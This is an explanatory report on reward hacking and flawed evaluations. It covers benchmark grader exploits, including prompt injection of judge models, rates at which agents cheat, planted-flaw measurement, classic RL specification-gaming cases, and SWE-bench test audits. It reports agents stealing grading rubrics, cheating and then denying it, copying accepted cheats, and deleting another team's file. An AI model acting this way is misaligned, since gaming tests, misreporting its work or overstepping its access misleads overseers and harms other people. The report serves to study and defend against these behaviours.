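Static analysers, which inspect code without running it, can easily find some of these flaws. For example, they can flag every place where a grader uses the Python function that executes text as code. BenchJack includes several static analysers, but Wang and colleagues warn that rules written in advance don't cover every pattern and do worst on "logic errors". They name two classes of these errors, prompt injection and evaluation logic gaps.

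Logic gaps are hard to detect with a tool that reads only the code, because whether something is a gap depends on what the designer wanted. Such a tool can recognize a dangerous function, which looks the same in any program, but it can't determine whether a missing score should count as a failure.

Prompt injection is a less obvious way for a submission to set its own score. The agent's answer is supposed to be evidence, but the judge model can read it as an instruction. This is the same fault of trust as running an answer as code. It is hard to find by searching the code, because pasting an answer into a prompt looks like ordinary text handling.

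Running a benchmark can reveal more about its checking logic than reading it. Wang and colleagues give designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, and one involves an agent that gives only empty responses. If a task awards this agent points, its checking logic has a gap. This test would have caught the first sorting checker, which accepted the empty list.

Accepting the empty list, however, was a specification error. Another item on the checklist is whether the grader calls the validation functions it imports. A grader that doesn't call them has an implementation bug, because it departs from its designer's rule. "Evaluation logic gaps" therefore covers both kinds of error. Weak string matching, for example, is a specification error if the designer decided that an answer need only contain the right word, but an implementation bug if the designer asked for an exact match. The isolation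 and trust faults are easier to classify as implementation bugs, since hardly any designer would decide to let a submission write its own score.

### Repairs that hold and repairs that don't

Wang and colleagues paired BenchJack with a second coding agent that repaired each benchmark after seeing the exploit. One round of repairs stopped almost all of the original exploits. BenchJack then audited the repaired benchmarks and found new exploits. Only four of the repairs cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable.

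The four successes were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. The attacker and the repairer continued for up to three rounds on these benchmarks, and the share of hackable tasks fell to zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on the other two.

The team chose these four benchmarks because their first repairs had held up, so others would probably do worse. A hack rate of zero means only that BenchJack could no longer find an exploit, and a more capable attacker might find one. As with Ray's strict verifiers, the test also needs to include honest solutions, since a harness that rejected everything would have a hack rate of zero.

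According to Wang and colleagues, the benchmarks that were hard to repair had riskier designs, such as running the agent and the grader in the same process. They call these flaws "not bugs to be patched, but design choices to be undone". They are still implementation bugs in this report's sense, because the "design" is that of the harness, not the reward. Fixing one may require moving the grader to another machine, but the difficulty of a repair doesn't show whether the fault is in the code or the rule.

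The flaw classes don't predict very well how hard a benchmark is to repair, either. The audit found the same two main flaws in SWE-bench Pro and FrontierSWE, but repairs largely fixed only four benchmarks, which included SWE-bench Pro and not FrontierSWE.

### How often agents use the openings

BenchJack had read each benchmark's code and was instructed to break the benchmark. An agent with ordinary instructions may never notice that it can set its own score, or may notice and still do the task as intended.

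The AI safety company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, gives the highest rate as 62.8%, followed by 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7.

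These rates measure cheating in general, not tampering with a grader specifically. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) says cheating includes reaching a goal in a way that undermines that goal and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. The scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software builds deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The agent did not alter a score, so even a perfectly isolated grader would not have prevented the deletion.

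The ranking is also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models could easily change with more runs. The gap between them and the worst is far too large to be explained by this uncertainty. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Other tests give very different rates. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) quotes the evaluation organisation METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of MirrorCode, including through elaborate efforts to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. This figure counts attempts to hack and comes from one unfinished set of tasks, so it can't be compared directly with Gray Swan's average.

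Seeing what other agents do also affects whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there were any teammates' submissions to see. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labeled rejected. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

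These agents all changed their behaviour without further training. Even if only one agent in a hundred finds a harness flaw when working alone, more may exploit it once agents share their work. How training on a flawed harness affects a model is a separate question.

### Planted flaws as a measuring instrument

Counting exploits requires a way to recognise them, and asking the agent is unreliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cyber tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Human reviewers can read the records of each run, but only for a limited number of runs.

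Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, plant the flaws themselves. They take an existing task and wrap it in a layer of software that passes on every action the agent takes. The layer offers the agent extra actions, such as listing and reading files, and contains exploits that the researchers put there. For each planted exploit h, the layer computes

h(o, a) = 1 if taking action a after observation o triggers the exploit, and 0 otherwise.

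The layer records when the agent opens the file that holds the hidden answer, so no one has to interpret the agent's reasoning or guess whether a suspiciously good result was legitimate.

The team applied this to text-based games that allowed four kinds of exploit. An agent playing alone could read a hidden solution or use a bug in the game's source code. In two-player games, it could read its opponent's instructions or insert text into what the opponent sees. Twelve models played 21 games, three in a row per trial. A trial counted as hacked if the agent triggered an exploit in any of its three games.

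| Planted exploit | Trials with an exploit, average of 12 models |
|---|---|
| Bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Reading the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| Hidden solution | 12.7% |
| Inserting text for the opponent | 3.8% |

On average, 17.2% of trials were marked as containing an exploit. Each trial has three games, and an exploit in one is enough to mark it, so the share of games with an exploit could be anywhere from 5.7% to 17.2%. Model averages ranged from 8.5% of trials for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

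Eleven of the twelve models used the code bug more often than they read the hidden solution. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but used the bug in 28% of trials. The difference could simply reflect which exploit was easier to notice, because the researchers left the faulty code where an agent could find it but hid the solution. The bug also appeared in five games, while the solution file appeared in 13. Models may also be more willing to exploit a bug than to use a stolen answer, perhaps because a player can regard a quirk in the code as part of the game.

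In separate experiments with five models, harder versions of the games generally led to more exploits. Explicitly forbidding hacking reduced exploits but didn't eliminate them. In a run of ten word games with a shared memory, a model that had used the hidden answer once almost always used it again.

The method counts actions, so it records a hack even when an agent opens the solution file while looking around and then ignores it. It also detects only the use of planted flaws and would miss a model that found a real one in the game software, so a low rate on planted flaws doesn't show that a harness is safe.

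*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the method to tasks closer to real programming work, taken from Terminal-Bench, one of the benchmarks that BenchJack defeated. It varies how much the agent's instructions reveal about the planted exploit, to test whether a warning can prevent exploits that the warning's author didn't foresee.

Roth and colleagues argue that the usual alternative, having a language model read the record of a run and decide whether the agent cheated, can be unreliable and expensive. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found such a judge highly effective in unambiguous cases on programming tasks, and adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly. A judge can also notice an exploit that nobody planted, so it is useful for finding new flaws even where planted flaws give a more dependable count.

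## Correct code that rewards the wrong behaviour

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gives the original account of a racing boat that went round in circles for bonus points. Isolating the grader and correcting its code would not have stopped this behaviour. Most people understand the goal of the game, CoastRunners, as finishing a boat race quickly and preferably ahead of the others. However, the game doesn't directly reward progress around the course; players earn points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games and trained an agent on the score.

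The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. Its average score was still 20% higher than human players' and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

According to OpenAI, the reward was the game's own score. Krakovna and colleagues later called the points for targets a shaping reward, meaning an extra reward for steps toward a goal, which suggests that somebody at OpenAI added the points to help the agent learn. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from AI research, say that training on the in-game score was the standard convention, and that a human player understands that the targets are not the main objective. The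 game's developers could rely on that understanding when they wrote the scoring rule, but OpenAI used the rule to train an agent that had only the score to guide it.

### When circling beats finishing

An invented game shows how such a rule goes wrong. Each target is worth 10 points and crossing the finish line is worth 200. The course has 30 evenly spaced targets and takes 100 seconds, so a boat that finishes earns 30 × 10 + 200 = 500 points, and its run ends there. After 15 seconds and four targets, the course passes a lagoon with three more targets. Circling the lagoon takes six seconds, which is just long enough for all three to reappear. A boat that turns in and completes k circles has

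40 + 30k points after 15 + 6k seconds.

The score reaches 490 points after fifteen circles and 520 after sixteen, so circling beats finishing in any run that lasts at least 111 seconds. In a five-minute run, circling earns 1,450 points, nearly three times as much as finishing.

With a time limit of 106 seconds, a boat also has time to circle once and then finish, which scores 530 points. At that limit or any longer one, the highest-scoring boat wastes time in the lagoon.

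Discounting later rewards strengthens the incentive to circle. If every second of delay multiplies a reward by 0.99, the finishing bonus is worth about 73 points at the start of the race. Circling then overtakes finishing after 93 seconds, if each circle's points are counted when the circle ends.

A programmer who checks the code against the rule will find that it adds 10 for each target and 200 for the finish, exactly as it should. The trouble comes from using this formula on this course:

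| Change to the game | Points for finishing | When circling overtakes finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 111 seconds |
| A circle takes 20 seconds | 500 | 335 seconds |
| The finishing bonus is 2,000 | 2,300 | 471 seconds |
| Each target pays only once | 500 | Never |

Slowing the circle, which changes only the course, or raising the bonus, which changes only the formula, postpones the problem without removing it. Rewarding each target only once removes it, and so would targets that stay down after a hit. Dharna and colleagues make the same point about the real game, arguing that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the layout had been slightly different or had no lagoon.

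The best policy also depends on the length of the run. A team that tested the original rule in 105-second runs would find that finishing was the best policy, and might conclude that the reward was sound.

### A score that stops tracking progress

OpenAI was wrong about how score and finishing were related. Other designers have knowingly used a score that was an imperfect measure of the goal because they had nothing better. NetHack is a text-based dungeon game in which the player must descend through about 50 levels, retrieve an amulet and get back out, which players call ascending. A program can easily detect an ascension, but ascensions are so rare that an agent rewarded only for ascending would have nothing to learn from. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the in-game score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper.

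*Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition that ranked programs by their number of ascensions, then by median score, then by mean score. Ascension was the real goal, but no program came close to it, so the median score determined the ranking.

In human play, score and success usually go together. In a sample of 20,000 human runs that ended in ascension, the average score was 6.98 million. But a player can ascend with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with a low score. Among the competing programs, whose best median score was 5,300, the link was weak because the rules rotated the starting character, and a team could not raise its median by doing better with characters already above it. Teams therefore concentrated on weak characters, and several entries kept them on the first dungeon level, away from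 dangerous monsters. This probably helps to explain why so many characters fainted from hunger, since a character that doesn't explore soon runs out of food.

Dharna and colleagues are only partly right that many high-scoring agents "learned" to camp on early levels. Hambro and colleagues describe the restriction to early levels as intentional and say that many teams pursued score at the expense of progress. Hand-written programs took the top three places overall. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winner stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8, and then descended rapidly. Human programmers had responded to the ranking rule much as a training algorithm might, so a quirk of reinforcement learning can't explain the camping.

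*The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the software used in the competition, had already called it "questionable" whether a reward based on score could train an agent to solve the game. Its own score-trained agents did explore downwards, and those playing a monk, one of the easier characters, reached level 5.4 on average. Score and progress rose together for a sturdy character in the early game, where researchers were most likely to check. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on the score but reports a separate measure of progress as a safeguard.

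### A condition left out

According to Krakovna and colleagues, the Lego-stacking reward described only part of the right outcome. It rewarded the height of the block's bottom face, which the agent could raise by stacking the block or by turning it upside down on the table, since turning it over lifts that face by the height of the block. They say a fuller rule would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

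The original paper describes the flip slightly differently. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) splits the task into stages. In the final version, the simulated arm earned 0.125 at each time step for having its fingers close to the brick, 0.25 once the brick was at least 3 centimetres above the table, and 1 once it was stacked. The paper lists the flip among the failures encountered while designing these rewards, and attributes it to a grasping reward "calculated with the wrong reference point on the brick". The arm was therefore exploiting a reward for picking the brick up, an intermediate stage of the task.

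The phrase "wrong reference point" sounds more like a coding error than a missing condition. If the designers meant the height of the brick's centre and the code measured its bottom face, an implementation bug caused the flip. If they had decided only that the brick should be high enough, their rule didn't specify which point to measure, and whoever wrote the code had to pick one. Popov and colleagues don't say which happened. Measuring from the centre would have removed most or all of the reward for flipping, though a high centre still wouldn't show that the brick was on top of the other one.

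### Paying twice for the same step

Like the boat's targets, shields in the strategy game StarCraft II came back after agents knocked them down. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of battles in the game in which a separate agent controls each unit. It describes good play as maximising damage dealt to enemy units while minimising damage received. The reward follows the first half of this description. According to *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agents earn the health that enemies lose, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning.

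Enemy Protoss units have shields that recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the benchmark's designers, told Dharna and colleagues that agents learned to exploit this by letting the shields recover and then damaging them again, instead of eliminating the units when they could.

Suppose three enemies have a combined 300 points of health and 150 points of shield. A straightforward win earns 450 for damage, 30 for kills and 200 for victory, or 680 in total. Wearing down the shields and letting them recover earns 150 each time. Agents that do this five times earn 750 points without killing anything, and they can still go on to win.

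The designers in effect assumed that agents could remove each point of health or shield only once. *SMAClite* (2023), a simplified version of the benchmark, explains that the original divides the reward by the enemies' total health and shields plus any bonuses, then multiplies it by 20. A battle should therefore yield between 0 and 20, but the total can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. In the example, a straightforward win gives exactly 20, and every extra round of shield damage adds about 4.4. A total above 20 shows that agents have collected points for the same shields more than once, but not that they did so on purpose, because shields can also recover during an ordinary battle. Subtracting points whenever shields recover would remove the gain from repeating the cycle, which is the idea behind potential-based shaping.

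Popov and colleagues had a related problem. Their arm sometimes held on to the brick without stacking it, because the reward for grasping would stop before the reward for stacking began. Under the final reward values, however, stacking yields more reward than holding on. An arm that receives no reward for ten steps while it places the brick loses 2.5. It then receives 0.75 more per step than it did by holding on, so it recovers the loss within four steps of a 150-step run. If the values were similar when the failure occurred, the reward correctly favoured stacking, and the arm had not yet discovered this. The StarCraft reward favoured the wrong behaviour, so better training would have made those agents worse.

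### A wrong account of what judges reward

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have kept the boat from circling. But a reward built from people's judgements depends on an assumption about how they judge, which can also be wrong. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to hold it, and the researchers had to add visual cues for depth.

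The GPT-2 project that suffered the reversed sign ran into a problem of this kind with its summaries, where the code worked properly. Human labellers made 60,000 comparisons between summaries of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, or of posts from the website Reddit. As with the book excerpts, the team trained GPT-2 on a reward model built from these choices. OpenAI measured how many sentences in the resulting summaries did not appear in the source, and the researchers judged 30 summaries from each set for accuracy:

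| Source of the summaries | New sentences, news | New sentences, Reddit | Accurate, news | Accurate, Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (reference summaries) | 96.7% | 98.9% | Not given | Not given |
| GPT-2 before this training | 91.7% | 96.3% | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained on labellers' choices | 2.5% | 29.0% | 29 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| GPT-2 trained to imitate references | 83.6% | 96.9% | 19 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
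| GPT-2 trained on both | 69.6% | 94.0% | 20 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The model trained on labellers' choices had learned to copy whole sentences, though somewhat selectively. It copied the first three words of a news article 77.6% of the time, but only 1.4% of the time if the article began with an uninformative preamble. Ziegler and colleagues are cautious about crediting the reward model for this, since GPT-2 already skipped preambles before the training.

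The model learned to copy partly because labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but none about copying, and a copied sentence is usually true. GPT-2 already copied occasionally, and those summaries were accurate, so training reinforced the copying.

This doesn't explain why labellers preferred the copied summaries to the human-written ones for 84% of news articles and 96% of Reddit posts. The researchers thought the human summaries were accurate and conveyed the overall message better. Labellers also slightly preferred a crude baseline, the first three sentences of the text, to the trained model. OpenAI attributes these preferences to labellers wanting to work quickly, since checking whether a summary copies the source is much faster than checking whether it is right. The agreement figures fit this explanation. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the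 researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time but with the labellers only 46%. Random choices would agree 25% of the time.

The designed reward was a prediction of which summaries labellers would choose, and the software seems to have computed it well, since labellers liked the results. The researchers' mistake was to expect the labellers' choices to match the researchers' idea of a good summary. One could also argue that the written instructions were the designed reward and that the labellers followed them badly. The shortcut would then be more like an implementation bug in a process run by people.

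Ziegler and colleagues warn that testing a model with the same pool of labellers shows only that it has learned to satisfy them. Feldt's final tests of the landing programs had the same weakness. Ziegler's team found the mismatch only by reading the summaries themselves.

How bad the error was depends on what the team wanted. OpenAI notes that its copying models were more truthful than the models that wrote their own sentences, which often got facts wrong. For someone who only needs accurate extracts, the copying model was easily the best of the four.

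### Misweighting, ontological and scope errors

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, made an early attempt to study such errors systematically. They wrote nine deliberately flawed rewards, or proxies, for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them, and measured the results with a separate true reward. They sorted the flaws into three types, which they illustrate with traffic control:

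| Type | Definition | Traffic example |
|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | The proxy includes the right considerations but gives them the wrong relative importance | Too small a penalty for acceleration, which raises carbon emissions |
| Ontological | The proxy uses a different quantity to capture the same concept | High average speed instead of short average journeys |
| Scope | The proxy measures the right thing in too small an area or period | Monitoring only motorways, which pushes congestion onto local streets |

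In the ontological example, an agent controlled cars joining a motorway and earned reward for the average speed of all the cars. Small neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger ones stopped their cars on the slip road. As an illustration, if 20 cars drive at 30 metres per second and one stands still, the average speed is about 28.6, which is higher than if all 21 drive at 27 to let the last car in. But the stationary car never arrives, so the average journey time gets much worse.

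Pan and colleagues report that five of the nine proxies led to a lower true reward. The five were one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the only scope error. Nine hand-picked examples can't establish which type is most dangerous. Pan and colleagues are also not quite consistent about which proxies are harmful. They list the misweighted reward for the Atari game Riverraid as harmless, but elsewhere report that training on it for longer reduced the true reward.

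Most of the proxies were positively correlated with the true reward, including several that agents later exploited. The correlation was lower for fully trained agents than for agents near the start of training. A proxy that looks sound when a designer checks it against the behaviour of weak agents may therefore fail for strong ones.

The CoastRunners and NetHack scores are ontological errors because they use points as a proxy for progress. The other cases are harder to classify. Pan and colleagues call a pandemic-response reward that ignored political cost an ontological error, which suggests that the Lego reward is one too. But omitting a condition is the same as giving it zero weight, so the Lego reward could equally be an extreme misweighting. The StarCraft reward counts shield losses but ignores shield recovery, which resembles a scope error, though it also gives too little weight to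 winning. The summaries are the hardest to classify because each type of error is defined by comparing two formulas, and nobody had a formula for a good summary.

To repair a reward, it often helps more to identify the false belief behind it than to classify the error. A designer who writes down an assumption, such as "agents can remove each shield point only once" or "labellers will prefer the summary that best conveys the message", can check whether it is true.

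The specification errors in this study were deliberate, but some agents also exploited an unplanned bug in the simulator. One Riverraid proxy rewarded a plane for staying alive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks generally flew better under this proxy and also scored more points in the game, so the proxy did no harm. Some agents, however, used the bug to hold the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on, and collected the survival reward without flying anywhere.

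## Cases that fit neither category cleanly

Some Riverraid agents exploited a bug in the simulator, not in the code that computed the reward. That code may have matched the proxy's formula, so it isn't obvious whether this was an implementation bug or a specification error. The same difficulty arises with other faulty environments, and with rewards whose design nobody wrote down apart from the code.

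### Faults in the simulated world

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with boxes, ramps and walls. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place. A game lasts 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers can't move and neither team scores, which gives the hiders time to prepare. At each step after that, the seekers earn 1 point if they can see any hider and lose 1 if they can't, and the hiders get the opposite reward.

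After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. The seekers needed another 75 million games to learn to climb in with ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in all, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, grab the box from above and ride it to the shelter.

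Nobody could travel this way on a real box. If a person stands on a box on a frictionless floor and pushes it, the box pushes back equally hard, so their shared center of mass doesn't move. In the simulator, the movement action applies a force F to the agent whether or not it is touching the ground, and nothing receives an opposite force. Because the agent is holding the box, both accelerate at F/(m + M), where m is the agent's mass and M is the box's.

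Baker and colleagues count this "box surfing" as one of six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy, but they also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" that exploit small inaccuracies in the environment. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that agents often exploit an environment or physics engine "in an unintended way".

The reward code seems to have implemented its rule correctly. Seekers earn points for seeing hiders, and the surfing seekers did see them. People who object to surfing object to how the seekers got their view, which the rule doesn't cover. The gap is therefore between the designed and the intended reward, though few people would fix it by rewriting the reward.

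It also helps to ask whether the simulator did what its designers had decided. The team defined movement as a force on the agent, without requiring the agent to be on the ground, and the simulator applied that force. The hiders found a different flaw. According to Dharna and colleagues, they learned to push a ramp into a corner at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Walls should stop ramps, so this looks like an implementation bug in the simulator, though it may not be one. If the physics engine's developers knowingly let objects overlap a little to save computing time, the engine worked as designed, and the mistake was relying on it for walls that had to be solid.

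Krakovna and colleagues blame such exploits on the designer's false assumptions, so they would probably not put much weight on this difference. They call the underlying problem "a failure of abstraction" and argue that it also matters in the real world, which has no simulator bugs. In their example, the designer of a traffic management system might assume, without saying so, that the routing infrastructure has no software bugs or security holes, but a sufficiently clever system could find one.

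Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment that supports this view because it involved no simulator. Bird and Layzell (2002) used an evolutionary algorithm to configure real electronic circuits, which had to produce a steady 25-kilohertz wave without the capacitors that normally set the frequency. One circuit that scored almost perfectly turned out to be a radio receiver, picking up signals from nearby computers. Those signals stayed steady for the two milliseconds that the scoring function measured. No part of the environment malfunctioned, but the scoring function relied on the assumption that a circuit would generate its own output.

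However, if every false belief made a task misspecified, there would be no implementation bugs at all. The GPT-2 team falsely believed that its refactor had left the sign of the reward unchanged, and the programmer of the sorting checker falsely believed that the loop reached the end of the list. The argument works best for beliefs about the world in which the agent acts, because a designer can check code against the design but has no complete design of the world to check those beliefs against.

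The distinction between an implementation bug and a specification error is less clear when the simulator is itself a neural network. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a network to predict what happens in the video game Doom, then trained an agent inside those predictions. The agent learned to move in ways that stopped the predicted monsters from shooting and put out fireballs as they began to form. No line of code was faulty, so the classification depends on what the designers' rule was. If it was to reward survival in Doom, the exploit is an implementation bug, because the software measured survival in an imperfect imitation; it is a specification error if the rule was to reward survival in the imitation, which the code did correctly but which was a poor choice of rule. Testing the agent in the real game would expose the exploit but wouldn't show which description is correct.

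### Sorting exploits by their repair

Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between flawed rewards and environmental weaknesses "necessarily fuzzy", and sort such cases partly by what would fix them. A case generally belongs under flawed rewards if the designers need to change what earns reward, and under environmental weaknesses if they need to fix a bug in the environment or add a constraint to it.

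One of Dharna and colleagues' examples comes from the StarCraft benchmark whose agents farmed regenerating shields. In early experiments without shaping rewards, the agents' reward kept rising, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. Jakob Foerster told Dharna and colleagues that when the researchers looked at the behaviour, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where the software let them control their units. The game's built-in AI then took over, and it was fairly good at winning battles. The team changed the boundary logic so that the built-in AI no longer intervened. Dharna and colleagues say they would have classified the case under flawed rewards if the team had instead penalised agents when the built-in AI took over.

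But the exploit was the same before anyone had chosen a repair. Suppose a win earns 1 and a loss 0, the built-in AI wins 80% of its battles, and half-trained agents win 30%. An agent that leaves the area, so that the built-in AI takes over, earns 0.8 on average, while one that fights earns 0.3. A penalty above 0.5 for leaving makes fighting the better choice. If the agents learn to win 90% of battles, fighting is better even without a penalty. Disabling the takeover removes the exploit however well the agents fight. Both repairs address the same flaw, and either could have been tried first.

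The designers' original decisions are a better guide to classifying this case than what they did afterwards. If they had decided that the agents would control their units for the whole battle, the software departed from that design, which makes this an implementation bug. If they had decided only that a win earns a point, this is a specification error, because their rule did not require the agents to win the battle themselves.

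An early version of hide-and-seek is just as hard to classify. The arena had no edge, so the hiders could grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The team then enclosed the arena and added a penalty for leaving it, set at 10 points in the published version. Dharna and colleagues admit that they could easily have put this case under flawed rewards.

Some exploits disappear without any change to the reward or the environment. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play Minecraft, starting from a model that had learned to imitate human players, and rewarded it for obtaining certain items. The agent found that if it clicked on an item in the recipe book and closed the inventory before the ingredients appeared in the crafting grid, the item showed up in its inventory anyway. The item was unusable and the game didn't count it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained. An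 agent that started from a model trained only on the first few minutes of human games didn't do this. If we judge by what removed the exploit, the fault was in the choice of starting model, even though the reward function would still have counted the unusable item.

An agent in NetHack exploited a similar weakness without any glitch in the game. Its task was to find a character called the Oracle, who lives several levels down. The agent stayed on the first level, where it killed and ate a yellow mold, a monster that causes hallucinations. While a character hallucinates, every monster keeps changing its appearance at random. Often, a nearby monster eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward function recorded a success. The agent's 40% success rate impressed the researchers until they watched it play.

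In both Minecraft and NetHack, the reward function relied on what the display showed. Minecraft's developers could remove the phantom items by fixing a bug, but hallucination is a normal part of NetHack, and removing it would damage a working game. Classifying cases by how they are repaired could easily separate these two, although the same mistake in the reward would have caused both.

Repairs are easy to observe, and a team with a broken experiment needs a list of possible repairs more than a theory. But the repair a team makes is weak evidence of where the mistake was made, because teams often choose the quickest one.

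### Tests that are also the specification

SWE-bench has almost no written specification apart from its tests, which come from each open-source project's own fix. A model receives the issue report and the code, but not the tests. Its repair passes if the tests that failed on the old code now pass and the tests of unrelated functions still pass.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of a 500-task version that engineers had already screened for faulty tests. The auditors chose the 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or 82 of them:

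| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | Tests for the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, which the report never mentions |
| Tests check for things the report doesn't ask for | 18.8% | Tests for the mathematics library SymPy cover three bugs, but the report describes one |
| Other faults | 5.1% | Not given |

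Accounts of this audit conflict. OpenAI reports that the flawed tests reject correct solutions, but Wang and colleagues, who built BenchJack, write that the tests "could pass with incorrect solutions". The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* describes the flaw correctly but wrongly applies the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark, and the true share could be higher because the audit didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

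The audit was also badly suited to finding the problem that Wang and colleagues describe. A model will usually pass a test that accepts incorrect repairs, and the auditors looked only at tasks that o3 often failed.

A test that rejects good fixes may still reject bad ones, but it can reward memory instead of skill. One task from the web framework Django requires an `edit_only` parameter that the task description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. It solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. On tasks like these, a model that remembers the original fix can pass where a model with an equally good new fix would fail.

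OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then audited that benchmark too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for two separate reviews. The review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and the review by software engineers found 249.

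This time the faults did include tests that let incomplete repairs pass. The agents assigned 4.1% of the benchmark (roughly 30 tasks) to this category, and the engineers assigned 9.4% (roughly 69 tasks). Both figures may be too low, because the filter partly used records of failed attempts, and weak tests produce few of those.

When pylint's tests reject a sound repair, the diagnosis depends on what counts as the designed reward:

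| What counts as the designed reward | Diagnosis |
|---|---|
| The bug report | Implementation bug, because the tests require a function name that the report doesn't |
| The tests themselves | No implementation bug is possible, so any error is in the specification |
| The builders' general rule that a repair must pass the original project's tests | Specification error, because the benchmark applies this rule correctly and the rule favours remembered fixes |

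The general rule fits the benchmark's history best. As OpenAI notes, developers write such tests to validate one specific change, not to set a standard for every possible solution. The pylint developers had written a function called `get_annotation`, so their tests could reasonably import it. The benchmark's builders assumed they could use the same tests to evaluate fixes by programmers who didn't know about that function.

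The SymPy task is harder to classify. Its tests came from a change that fixed three bugs, but its description came from the report of only one. If the builders meant to pair each report with only the tests for that report, the mismatch was an implementation bug. If they meant to use all the tests from the original change, it was a specification error.

### Who decides what counts as a malfunction

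The philosopher Raymond Turner, in *Specification* (2011), explains why the choice of document matters. The same text can serve as a description of a machine or as its specification, and when the two disagree, the machine is wrong only if the text is a specification; otherwise the text is wrong. A text becomes a specification because people give it that authority, so reading SWE-bench's tests more closely won't show whether they have the authority to define a good repair.

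Saul Kripke made a related point about machines in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). The book is best known for what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) calls a "sceptical challenge" to the idea that there are facts about what words mean. Kripke invents an operation called quus, which gives the same answer as plus when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If someone has only added numbers below 57, their past use of the plus sign fits both operations, according to a summary on the philosophy database PhilPapers. The sceptic asks what makes it true that they meant plus rather than quus.

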